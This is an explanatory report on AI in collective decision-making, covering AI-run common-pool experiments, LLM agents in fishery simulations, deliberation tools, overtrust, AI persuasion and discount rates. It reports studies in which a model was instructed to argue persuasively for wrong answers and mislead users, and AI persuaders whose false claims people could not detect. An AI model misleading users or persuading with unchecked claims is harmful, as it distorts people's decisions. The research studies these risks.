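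Small errors grow quickly in an epidemic forecast. If each infected person infects 1.1 others, cases rise by a factor of 1.8 over six rounds of infection, but if each infects 1.3, they rise by a factor of 4.8. Unlike a weather forecast, an epidemic forecast can also change the outcome it predicts, because people change their behaviour when they hear it.

AI has recently done better at forecasting disease. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025) describes a Google system that uses a language model to repeatedly rewrite forecasting programs, keeping the changes that improve their scores. The system produced 14 models that predicted COVID-19 hospital admissions better than the CDC's combined forecast. But this was a test on past data for a disease with years of records, which forecasters would not have in the first weeks of a new pandemic.

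### Help for attackers

The skills that help a scientist design a treatment can also help somebody make a biological weapon. In July 2025, OpenAI began treating ChatGPT agent, as a precaution, as highly capable in biology under its safety rules. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but that it hadn't crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. These are the companies' own judgements, and nobody can safely test them by having someone try to build a real weapon with a model's help.

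## Can AI help people share scarce resources?

AI could ease a shortage of water, food or minerals by helping people produce more or share what they have. Producing more depends largely on discovery, as developing new drugs does. Sharing requires deciding who goes without, and most of the evidence on whether AI can help with those decisions comes from games and simulations.

### Producing more

KoBold Metals, an American company, uses AI to decide where to drill for metals. Its best-known project is Mingomba, a large copper deposit in Zambia. Earlier companies found the deposit, and KoBold's AI helped to map it. KoBold doesn't expect to mine it until the 2030s.

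AI might also find a substitute for a scarce metal. In November 2023, Google DeepMind announced that its system GNoME had predicted 2.2 million new crystals, about 380,000 of them stable. A stable crystal is one that, according to calculations, wouldn't break down into other compounds, though it may still be impossible to make or have no use. The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the predictions in 2024 and found little evidence of materials that were new, credible and useful. Some of the predicted crystals contained radioactive elements that are themselves extremely scarce.

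In May 2025, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) announced that it had no confidence in the data or findings of *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024), a working paper by an MIT doctoral student. The paper had seemed to offer better evidence, reporting that scientists at a large company discovered 44% more materials when they had an AI tool. That figure is no longer sound evidence that AI speeds up materials research, but MIT's announcement doesn't show that AI fails to do so.

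AI also adds to demand for scarce resources. Galaz and colleagues point out that data centres use fresh water for cooling, as do many of the power stations that supply them, sometimes in places where water is already scarce. They warn that building more data centres could increase tensions over water rights, land and rare earth minerals.

### An AI manager for a common pool

The best experiment on sharing put an AI in charge of a pool that real people depended on. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, had groups of four play a game for money, which went as follows:

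1. A manager divides flowers from a pool of 200 among the four players.
2. Each player keeps some of the flowers as earnings and returns the rest.
3. The returned flowers grow by 40% and go back into the pool, which can never hold more than 200.
4. The manager divides the new pool, and so on for 40 rounds, unless the pool runs out first. The players don't know how many rounds there will be.

If the manager hands out *E* flowers and the players return *C*, a pool of *R* becomes

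min(200, R − E + 1.4C).

Suppose the manager hands out all 200 flowers, 50 to each player. The players can refill the pool by returning about 143 of them (200/1.4), so each can keep about 14 flowers every round. If they keep everything, they get 50 each and the game ends. But when the manager always divides the pool equally, a player who returns a flower adds 1.4 flowers to the pool and gets only 0.35 back in the next round, so each player is tempted to free ride on what the others return.

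The researchers first tried managers that followed a fixed formula:

offer to a player = w × R/4 + (1 − w) × R × p,

where *p* is the player's share of everything the group returned in the previous round. When *w* is 1, everyone gets the same. When *w* is 0, players get back in proportion to what they returned, and "mixed" in the table below is halfway between the two.

To train the AI manager, the researchers collected several hundred games between people and built neural networks that imitated the players. The AI practised on these virtual players by reinforcement learning, trying many ways of dividing the pool and keeping what increased its reward, which was the total that the players took home. Each manager then ran games for 40 new groups of people.

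| Manager | Games that lasted all 40 rounds | Games that lasted with all four players still receiving flowers |
|---|---|---|
| Equal (w = 1) | 5% | 5% |
| Mixed (w = 0.5) | 30% | 30% |
| Proportional (w = 0) | 60% | 0% |
| AI | 65% | More than half of the 65% |

The equal manager failed because free riders lost nothing. The proportional manager penalised them too harshly. A player who returned nothing even once got no flowers in the next round, so had nothing to return and could never rejoin. Many of those games ended with only one player contributing to the pool.

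Players under the AI manager earned about 150% more in total than players under the proportional manager, which produced the highest total of any formula. Their earnings were also more equal. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone gets the same and approaches 1 when one person gets everything, was just over 0.2 under the AI and just under 0.4 under the proportional manager. The researchers had not trained the AI to make earnings more equal.

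### The rule behind the AI's success

When the pool was low, the AI gave more to players who had returned a lot and cut off free riders, usually for one to five rounds. It then made them a generous offer to draw them back in. When the pool was full, it divided the flowers more equally.

The researchers turned this into a rule that a person can follow. They kept the formula but let *w* depend on the size of the pool:

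w = (R/200)²².

Because the power is high, the manager divides the pool almost entirely by contribution until the pool is nearly full. The table shows how this affects somebody who returned nothing in the last round.

| Flowers in the pool | Weight on equal division (w) | Offer to a player who returned nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 50 |
| 190 | 0.32 | 15 |
| 180 | 0.10 | 4 |
| 150 | 0.002 | Less than 1 |

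A free rider therefore gets almost nothing until the others have rebuilt the pool, then gets enough to take part again. In simulations, rules that let free riders back earlier did worse because the offers were too small to help them.

With new players, the simple rule produced about as much as the AI and divided it more equally. A retrained AI later produced somewhat more than the rule but again divided it less equally. Players strongly preferred the rule, which they judged fairer and easier to understand. But the comparison wasn't quite even, because the researchers had explained how the rule worked and had told players only the AI's goal.

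The rule may be the experiment's most useful result. A water authority could debate it, test it in one district and drop it if it failed, without letting an AI control the pumps. Koster and colleagues likewise suggest that AI could inform policymakers rather than replace them.

But the game left out much of what makes sharing hard. Players couldn't take flowers that the manager hadn't offered, whereas a farmer with his own well can pump more than his quota. Players also had no say in who managed the pool. They all came from Britain or the United States, and they played for small bonuses rather than their livelihoods.

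### Can AI systems share with one another?

If governments let AI agents negotiate or manage quotas for them, those agents will have to show restraint too. Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, tested whether language models do this in a simulation called GovSim. In one version, five copies of a model fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month they choose their catches privately, then see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses.

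Together, the agents can catch 50 tons a month, or 10 each, indefinitely. Catching even slightly more soon depletes the lake. If each takes 12 tons a month, the lake holds 80 tons in the second month and 40 in the third, less than the 60 the agents would take.

Most of the models never made the resource last the full 12 months. The best, GPT-4o, succeeded in 8 of 15 runs, including runs of two similar games about a pasture and a polluted river. When the researchers added a selfish newcomer, it succeeded in 5 of 15. These are too few runs to establish the size of the effect.

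Agents that couldn't communicate overused the resource by 22% more than those that could. Reminding agents that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount made the resource last four months longer on average. The researchers intended this as a moral prompt, to make the agents consider what would happen if everybody did the same. But it also gave them the sustainable limit, so part of the improvement may have come from not having to work it out.

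In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) repeated the fishing game and confirmed that large models could keep the lake from being fished out, while small ones failed without the reminder. They also found that stronger models in mixed groups could influence weaker ones to fish more sustainably.

Newer models seem much better at conserving fish when there are enough for everyone. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tested eight of them in a harder version of the fishery, though none was among the strongest systems of 2026. Each of the five agents needs seven fish a round and starves if it can't catch them or draw on its savings. In half the runs, the agents could write laws, such as catch limits, and vote on them.

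| Fishery | Sustainable catch per round (the group needs 35) | Lasted 12 rounds: without laws / with laws | Lasted and nobody starved: without laws / with laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful | 50 | 73% / 85% | 53% / 75% |
| Tight | Falls to 32.5 | 20% / 23% | 5% / 5% |
| Too small | Falls to 28 | 20% / 25% | 0% / 3% |

With plentiful fish and no laws, 73% of runs lasted, compared with an average of 13% for the models in GovSim's main comparison. The gap is large, though the two games differ too much for an exact comparison. Laws appeared to help further, but the gain in runs without starvation was not statistically significant once Rehm corrected for the number of comparisons.

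Most groups failed when fish were scarce. In the smallest fishery, the group could survive only if somebody left or it had savings. The agents often proposed laws to expel a member but nearly always voted them down. Rehm then varied how one such law worked and what voters saw in a preview. It passed 8% of the time when it expelled someone immediately and the preview named that person, and 55% of the time when the expulsion would happen later and the preview showed no effects.

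In another test, Rehm gave each group a reserve of 100 fish. The smallest fishery falls short by 7 fish a round, so the reserve could have covered the gap for 14 rounds, longer than the whole game. With the reserve, 11 of 40 groups got through without starvation, compared with 1 of 40 without it, and ten of those 11 kept all five members. The other 29 groups failed even though they had enough fish.

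Unequal power also makes cooperation harder. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026), four agents drew money from a pool that doubled each round, up to a limit of $120. When the agents were equals, five of the six models in the main comparison, including GPT-5, kept the pool going in every run. When one agent could move last and take everything that was left, GPT-5 failed in every run and only GPT-4o always succeeded.

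The results among equals look better than GovSim's partly because agents gain less by taking extra. GPT-4o succeeded in all of its runs among equals, compared with about half of its GovSim runs. In Borah's game, the agents split the value of whatever stays in the pool, so an agent that takes an extra $3 gains one point but immediately loses three quarters of a point from its share of the remainder.

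The instructions also make a big difference. *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of prompting agents to reason in GovSim without communication. The total gain was 207 when each agent tried to predict what the others would do, and 400 when each worked out a division of labour from the shared situation and its own role. In Rehm's experiments, one sentence of framing could raise the share of agents voting for their own removal from 2.5% to 91%. A government that sent an AI agent to negotiate over water would therefore need to know who had written the other side's instructions, and how.

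### From games to treaties

A single party that breaks the rule can empty the GovSim lake. Suppose five countries share it, and four keep to 10 tons each while the fifth takes 30. The lake would hold 60 tons in the second month, and the same catches, 70 tons in total, would empty it. The four could save the lake by catching only 5 tons each from the start, since 20 + 30 = 50. But the fifth country would then catch six times as much as any of them, which gives it a strong reason to keep taking 30.

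Koster's manager could cut off a free rider. A treaty organisation usually can't, because a country that leaves a water treaty still has its wells. Members would have to withhold something else, such as trade, as they do under the Montreal Protocol. Nordhaus has proposed a similar penalty for climate agreements.

RICE-N, a simulation released in 2022 by researchers at the software company Salesforce and the Montreal institute Mila, resembles a treaty negotiation. It extends a model that Nordhaus helped to develop and divides the world into 27 fictional regions. An AI agent runs each region and learns how much to invest, trade and cut emissions. In one negotiating procedure, each region proposes to every other region how much each of the two should cut its emissions, and the other region accepts or refuses.

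The simulation then prevents regions from cutting less than they agreed to. It can therefore compare how well procedures work if everyone complies, but it can't show whether countries would comply. Researchers could let regions break their promises and see which penalties kept them in the agreement, though the results would still depend on how closely the agents resembled governments. Koster's virtual players predicted people's behaviour well because they had learned from hundreds of very similar games, but there aren't hundreds of climate treaties to learn from.

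### Does an agreement drafted by AI bind anyone?

AI might also help before a treaty exists, by finding wording that people with different views can accept. Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a system to do this and described it in Science in 2024. They named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that legitimate decisions come from reasoned exchange among free and equal citizens.

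Each member of a small group writes down an opinion on a public question. A language model drafts several statements for the whole group, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The system picks a winner by combining the predicted rankings as if they were votes. The members criticise the winning statement, and the system revises it.

In the experiments, which involved more than 5,000 people in Britain, participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. That is a modest advantage, and the mediators weren't professionals. But unlike a team of mediators, one machine could serve thousands of groups at once.

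Endorsing a statement is also much easier than giving something up. Agreeing to one didn't require the participants to pay a tax or leave a field unwatered.

*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) argues that a legitimate decision requires people to justify their views to one another, and perhaps change them in the process, because adding up what they already want is not enough. The paper cites evidence that citizens accept even unfavourable outcomes more readily when they believe the process was fair and inclusive. A machine may find the same compromise for them without making them any more willing to accept it.

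They are not against using AI for this. Citizens' assemblies usually have only 50 to 200 members, and AI could let far more people take part by summarising arguments, translating and keeping discussions civil. But they want AI kept out of the decision itself. They also warn that summaries by language models often underrepresent minority views, and that saving people the work of understanding each other would defeat the purpose. (AI can be highly persuasive too, so a system that drafts a consensus could also push people towards it.)

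Public deliberation matters more when a government has to impose the cost of an agreement on its own people, as it would if it ordered thousands of farmers to pump less water from a shared aquifer. No one could watch every well, so the quotas would depend partly on the farmers' willingness to keep to them. The Montreal Protocol, by contrast, didn't need a worldwide public debate, because complying was cheap.

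A system rewarded for agreement may also produce vague text. Two countries might both endorse a statement that they should use the aquifer fairly and protect it for their grandchildren, because it doesn't say whose wells will close. Similarly, Rehm's agents passed an expulsion law far more often when the preview showed no victim. Before treating widespread agreement as a mandate, a government could show each farmer the quota the text implies and ask again.

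## Do people and governments trust AI too much?

People often trust AI too much. In experiments, many follow AI advice that is wrong, and the advice makes them more confident. They are slow to notice the problem unless they learn the right answer soon afterwards, which is unlikely when the question is how to share an aquifer or prepare for a pandemic. But people also reject good advice from machines, and in a large Dutch experiment, civil servants deferred to an algorithm no more than to a human expert.

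### A robot in a fake fire

*Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette et al., 2016) reports the best-known experiment on overtrust. A robot guided each participant to a meeting room, but for half of them it went into the wrong room on the way. The experimenters then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm. When participants came out, the robot was pointing towards an exit they had never seen, although they could have left by the door they came in through. All 26 followed the robot, including those who had seen it go into the wrong room minutes earlier.

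In a small follow-up, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most participants still didn't leave the way they had come in.

A test of twenty-six people in a university building isn't much evidence about real fires. The participants had only seconds to decide, and some may have guessed that they were in no danger. Even so, it is striking that a recent and obvious failure made no difference.

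### Wrong answers, held with more confidence

People who consult a chatbot usually have more time to think. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 359 people seven puzzles, each with a wrong answer that comes to mind immediately. In a famous puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

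A third of the participants worked alone. The others could ask a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others.

| | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

Participants consulted the chatbot on about half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its wrong answers 80% of the time and its right answers 93% of the time, so they were only slightly better than chance at telling the two apart. Their average confidence was 77%, compared with 65% for people working alone, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

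But following an unreliable adviser isn't always foolish. If the chatbot is right on a share *p* of the puzzles, and people go on using it in the same way, having it available improves their results when

71.0p + 31.5(1 − p) > 45.8, so p > 36%.

A chatbot that was right only half the time would therefore have raised its users' average score to about 51%. They would still have trusted it too much, because they would have done better by checking its answers.

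Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked participants questions that their AI nearly always got wrong, so that following its advice would be a clear mistake. The questions were about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and participants could always decline to answer. The table gives the results of one of their five experiments, for participants who had no money at stake.

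| | No AI | AI available |
|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 17% | 1% |
| Answered correctly | 28% | 10% |
| Average confidence (out of 100) | 30 | 76 |

In another experiment, people saw the advice without asking for it, much as they see AI summaries above search results. The share of questions they declined to answer fell from 35% to 1%.

These results show that a ready answer makes people much less willing to admit that they don't know. For a government, "we don't know" can be the right conclusion, for example about how far a water table can fall before the wells turn salty, and it is often a reason to pump less until somebody finds out. The results don't show how often AI misleads people, because the researchers chose the questions to make it fail, and some stronger models got most of them right.

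People may trust AI too much because fluent language normally comes from someone who understands what they are talking about. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) suggests that people perceive a mind behind a chatbot's sentences much as they see faces in clouds.

Expertise only partly protects people from trusting AI too much. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors answered medical questions alone and then with a language model. Their accuracy rose from 71% to 83%, but doctors who had the right answer gave it up about 35% of the time when the model gave a different one.

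### Do people learn when to doubt it?

If people could learn from experience which systems to trust, overtrust might be temporary. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with psychology students. The students answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5, which the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. The model was right in all of the first four conversations for some students and wrong in all four for others.

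In the third of their four experiments, the last conversation was about the question the student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average). The model always argued for the wrong answer. The table shows how often it succeeded.

| | Model had been right four times | Model had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Students learned the correct answer after each conversation | 67% | 21% |
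| Students didn't learn the correct answers | 38% | 48% |

The difference in the bottom row is small enough to be chance, so without feedback, students who had heard four wrong arguments were no more careful than those who had heard four right ones. With feedback, they became much more careful. But in the first experiment, where the final question was one the student was unsure about, a model that students had seen fail four times still persuaded 61% of them.

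Of the students who had good evidence that the model was reliable, and trusted it accordingly, 67% gave up a correct answer they had been almost sure of because of the model's output. This is the most worrying result in the table. It suggests that feedback protects people from a system that is always bad, but may leave them more exposed when a usually reliable system fails.

Feedback also didn't tell students whether the model was wrong because of incompetence or misalignment. In the first experiment, the researchers had instructed the unreliable model to mislead. Students given this model could see that it was failing, but they rated honest error and deliberate misleading as about equally likely.

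The participants were undergraduates who had only four short conversations, much less experience than regular users have. But more exposure doesn't necessarily improve judgement. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), people became more confident in an AI from seeing its advice, whether or not they relied on it.

People get much more feedback on some shared problems than on others. Weather forecasters get it every day, but a health ministry may use a pandemic plan only once in a generation, and ministers get none on a treaty they rejected. Overtrust is therefore likely to last longest in decisions about the distant future and about how countries should share costs.

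### When people trust AI too little

Older research found that people trusted algorithms too little. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), who named this "algorithm aversion", had people watch a statistical model make forecasts, such as how well business students would do. People who had seen the model make mistakes became less willing to bet on it instead of a human forecaster, even when they had also seen it do better than the human.

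This is more consistent with the results of Jones and colleagues than it may seem, because in both cases people lost trust when they saw errors. They had good reason to lose trust in a chatbot that was always wrong, but much less reason to lose trust in a model that made some errors and still outperformed the alternative. Seeing errors moves trust in the right direction, but it can also lower trust too much, as false alarms do with warning systems.

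This may affect chatbots less than statistical models, perhaps because chatbots can argue back. In the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, students followed advice from language models 83% of the time and from human advisers 65% of the time.

Governments can also make mistakes by trusting advice selectively. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands in which participants received a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert. They found no automation bias in any of the three, since participants followed the algorithm no more readily than the expert. In the second experiment, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about an ethnic group, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert.

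The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, didn't show this selective pattern. But it took place shortly after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority, relying partly on a discriminatory algorithm, wrongly accused thousands of parents of benefit fraud. The researchers suspect that the scandal made civil servants unusually alert to bias, in which case their good performance may not last.

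Officials who accept everything an AI recommends repeat its mistakes, while those who accept only the recommendations that fit their prejudices add a new error and can present the result as the AI's neutral output. These two problems need different safeguards.

Knowing more about AI doesn't always make people less likely to overtrust it. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, as they might in a military setting, with advice from an AI or a human. People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to it. Those who knew a little tended to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, so military officers might behave differently. But the result gives governments some reason to worry about officials who have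 just enough experience of AI to be comfortable with it.

### AI as a persuader

An adviser that argues well is harder to resist. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and elsewhere compared AI with skilled human persuaders in about 19,000 text conversations. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who prepared in advance and could win up to £1,000.

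Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation. On average, the debaters shifted ratings by 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated topic did, and AI shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Some of the debaters returned after eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI, but they still did worse than it.

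The AI seems to have won mainly by saying more. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost at once, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Across all human and AI groups, persuasion was strongly correlated with the number of factual claims per conversation.

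That would be good news if the claims were true, but participants could hardly tell whether they were. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether participants felt it had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of mind.

AI also persuaded people to give more to charity. The researchers gave each participant a £1 bonus and let them donate some or all of it to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, a conversation with AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, while one with a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence.

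Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and its effect on donations was undetectable after four and a half months. A single conversation with an AI may therefore have little lasting influence. But an AI has many chances to influence a minister who consults it every week, and some decisions, such as signing a treaty, are hard to reverse even after the effect has worn off.

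People can change their minds after hearing good arguments without trusting AI too much, but a quick, detailed case is convincing whether or not its details are right. The AI made an average of 37 factual claims per conversation, and an official who receives that many in a few minutes is unlikely to check them all.

### What happens in institutions?

The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, surveys people in many countries about AI through its Global Dialogues. In 2025 it reported that respondents trusted AI chatbots more than their elected representatives, though they trusted the companies that make chatbots less. These answers reflect people's views of politicians as much as their views of AI. They also measure an attitude, and someone who trusts a chatbot more than a senator may not want either to make decisions such as setting the price of water. But if a government used AI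 to make an unpopular decision look impartial, some voters might accept it.

Governments and their contractors have already published AI-assisted work without checking it properly. In 2025, the consulting firm Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee of about A$440,000 for a report to the Australian government on an automated system for penalising welfare recipients. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, had noticed that the report cited works that don't exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. The corrected version disclosed that Deloitte had used GPT-4o.

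In May 2025, the Trump administration's Make America Healthy Again (MAHA) commission published a report on children's health with more than 500 citations. The news outlet NOTUS found that seven of the cited studies didn't exist. The Washington Post found markers in some of the report's web addresses that suggested someone had used OpenAI's tools. The White House blamed formatting errors and issued a corrected version. Later that year, journalists in Newfoundland and Labrador found false citations in a health workforce plan that the Canadian province had bought from Deloitte.

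Three reports are too few to show how common the problem is. But in each case, both the people who wrote the report and the government that released it missed the errors, and outsiders found them. A false reference is about the easiest AI error to detect, because anybody can look it up. Officials who miss false references are likely to miss a forecast that is subtly too optimistic.

Ibrahim and colleagues looked for a broader trend in 1,339 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. They used three language models to identify cases where people had relied on an AI without adequate checking. The yearly number of such cases has risen as AI has spread, and they have remained a substantial share of all incidents. This is consistent with people using AI more but no more carelessly than before, though reported incidents aren't enough to settle the question.

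Experts rank the risk of overreliance on AI differently depending on the question they are asked. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see one another's reasons and can revise their answers. Overreliance and unsafe use came eighth out of 24 risks when the experts chose the three that worried them most over the next five years, but 20th when they rated how severe the harm from each would be.

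The researchers offer two explanations for the gap. Experts rated severity only for risks in their own field but could choose any risk as a top concern, and their concerns may include harms that the severity scale didn't capture. A third possible explanation is that overreliance often causes harm through other risks on the list. False information, for example, ranked among the five most severe risks, and it does most of its harm when people believe it. Overreliance could therefore rank low as a separate danger and still make several other risks worse.

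The experts gave most of the responsibility for dealing with AI risks to governments and the developers of general-purpose AI, and much less to users. Many large companies that use AI don't discuss its risks at all. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, estimate that 62% of the world's 1,000 largest listed companies publicly acknowledge none of the same 24 risks. (A company may of course manage a risk without writing about it.)

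### What makes users more careful?

Having the AI explain itself may not prevent misplaced trust, because explanations can make people trust it more even when it is wrong. In the doctors' experiment, when the model's answer came with a citation that supported it, doctors who had been wrong were more likely to accept a correction, but doctors who had been right were much less likely to keep their original answer.

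| | No supporting citation | Supporting citation |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, model right: doctor accepts the correction | 34% | 77% |
| Doctor right, model wrong: doctor keeps the right answer | 92% | 35% |

A citation thus raises the good outcome by 43 points and lowers the other by 57. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, a citation helps only when the model is right in more than 57% of such disagreements. Answers with citations may have differed from the rest in other ways, so the citations may not explain the whole change.

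Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) had people solve mazes with an AI's help, and found that explanations reduced overreliance when they made it easy to check an answer that would otherwise have been hard to check. This suggests that a model of an aquifer should show officials which test wells its estimate depends on, so that they can measure one. That would probably reduce overreliance more than a fluent paragraph about the model's reasoning.

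Another approach is to make users think before they accept the AI's advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested several ways of doing this with 199 people, such as having them decide for themselves before they saw the AI's suggestion. These designs reduced overreliance more than explanations did, and people who enjoy demanding thinking benefited most. But people liked the most effective designs least, so a company that wants satisfied customers has little reason to adopt them on its own.

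It also helps somewhat when an AI expresses uncertainty. Kim and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions with an AI search tool. When the tool began its answers with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and got more questions right, though they still relied on it too much. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect. But the AI has to express uncertainty at the right times, and Ibrahim and colleagues point out that current language models can't reliably express how uncertain their answers are.

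There is less evidence on training. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) taught 24 people to run a simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system with an automated assistant that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the assistant fail during training checked its later advice more thoroughly, although they didn't check everything they should have. The study was small and tested an older kind of system, but it suggests that practice with real failures may be worth including in any course that warns officials about them.

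Paying people for accuracy helps only modestly. Marcoccia and colleagues paid some participants 10 cents for each right answer and took away 10 cents for each wrong one. Among people with access to AI, this raised the share of correct answers from 10% to 17%, about half the 33% scored by people who had the same incentive but no AI. Shaw and Nave combined payment with immediate feedback and found that wrong advice still lowered accuracy.

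Feedback had the largest effect in these experiments, at least when the AI was consistently wrong. When feedback comes too slowly, an institution can create its own. Airport security services do this by inserting images of fake weapons into X-ray scans to test whether staff notice them. A water ministry could add questions with known answers and some deliberately wrong advice to what its officials receive from an AI, then tell them the same day what they had missed. This would show how carefully the officials were checking, but would be weak evidence about whether the AI was misaligned.

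## Why is AI advice on large collective decisions hard to check?

AI advice on the biggest decisions can't be tested against known answers, because nobody knows in advance how two countries should divide an aquifer or how fast the world should cut its emissions. The results of a decision may take decades to appear, and part of the advice is a value judgement that no result could confirm. Asking several AI systems helps less than it seems to, because they tend to make the same mistakes.

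### Results that take decades

Suppose one forecasting system is right 90% of the time and another 70%. After 100 daily weather forecasts, the first will have been right about 90 times and the second about 70, so the better system is easy to identify. But if each makes a single forecast about 2075, both will probably be right, and the better system is only about 1.3 times as likely to be right as the other (0.9/0.7).

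*The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 bestseller commissioned by a think tank called the Club of Rome, shows how slow checking can be. Donella Meadows and her colleagues used a computer model, World3, to simulate how population, industry, food, resources and pollution affect one another. They concluded that if economic growth continued without regard for the environment, living standards and population would fall sharply before 2100.

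*Update to Limits to Growth* (Herrington, 2021) compared four scenarios from the 2004 version of the World3 model with the data available in 2019.

| Scenario | Main assumption | Outcome | Fit to the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Past trends continue | Collapse as resources run out | In between |
| Business as usual 2 | The same, with twice the resources | Collapse from pollution | Among the closest two |
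| Comprehensive technology | Exceptionally fast technological progress as well | Growth stops, followed by a moderate decline | Among the closest two |
| Stabilised world | Societies also change their priorities | Population and welfare level off | Least close |

In one of the two best-fitting scenarios, pollution ruins harvests and health, while in the other, new technology prevents the worst. A government deciding how far to rely on technology would want to know which scenario the world is following, but 47 years after the book came out, the data still didn't show this. Herrington explains in the Club of Rome's *Data check on the world model that forecast global collapse* (2021) that several variables don't differ much between the scenarios until after 2020.

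The model also changed while people were checking it. Graham Turner compared the original scenarios with 30 and then 40 years of data, and both times found that business as usual fitted best. Herrington used the revised version and got a different answer. *Recalibration of limits to growth* (Nebel, Kling and colleagues, 2024) then adjusted the model's parameters to match newer data. The recalibrated model still showed a collapse, but most of the peaks were higher and came a few years later.

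Updating a model as data arrive is sensible, but it makes the original forecast harder to prove wrong. Meadows and her colleagues meant the scenarios in *The Limits to Growth* to show how the global system behaves, not to give dates. Critics who mocked the book for predicting that resources would run out by 1990 had misread it.

An AI adviser would be even harder to judge. Developers now replace their models every few months, so the model that recommended a 50-year water treaty would be out of use long before anyone knew whether the treaty had worked. A good result would be little evidence that whichever system the ministry was using by then gave good advice.

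### Value judgements in the advice

Most climate policies cost money now and prevent harm later, so anyone recommending one has to decide how much a future harm counts today. Economists do this with a discount rate. At a rate *r*, damage *D* that occurs in *t* years is worth

D / (1 + r)^t

today. The second column of the table applies this to $1,000 of damage a century from now. The third gives official American estimates of the harm done by a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020, from the EPA's *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023). (The EPA is the US Environmental Protection Agency. Its rates vary over time, so the first column gives the rates it used for the near term.)

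| Discount rate | $1,000 of damage in 100 years is worth | Harm from one tonne of CO₂ | Should a country pay $200 to avoid that tonne? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | $226 | $340 | Yes |
| 2.0% | $138 | $190 | No, but it is close |
| 2.5% | $85 | $120 | No |

Two advisers could predict the same floods and failed harvests but give opposite recommendations because one discounted future costs and benefits at 1.5% a year and the other at 2.5%. Evidence about interest rates can narrow the choice of discount rate, but how much people not yet born should count is an ethical question.

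The choice of discount rate is also political. After an order by President Trump in 2017, the EPA used rates of 3% and 7% and tried to count only the harm to the United States. At 7%, $1,000 of damage in 100 years is worth $1.15 today, so almost nothing that happens to later generations could justify spending much now.

When a minister asks an AI whether a policy is worth the money, the answer depends on a discount rate, which the AI may not mention. *EconEvals* (2025) tested 16 language models by asking them to choose, on a user's behalf, between $100 now and a larger sum later. All but one chose consistently enough for the researchers to infer an interest rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5's choices implied a lower rate than those of the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so a government that switched to the newer model might get a different recommendation from the same evidence.

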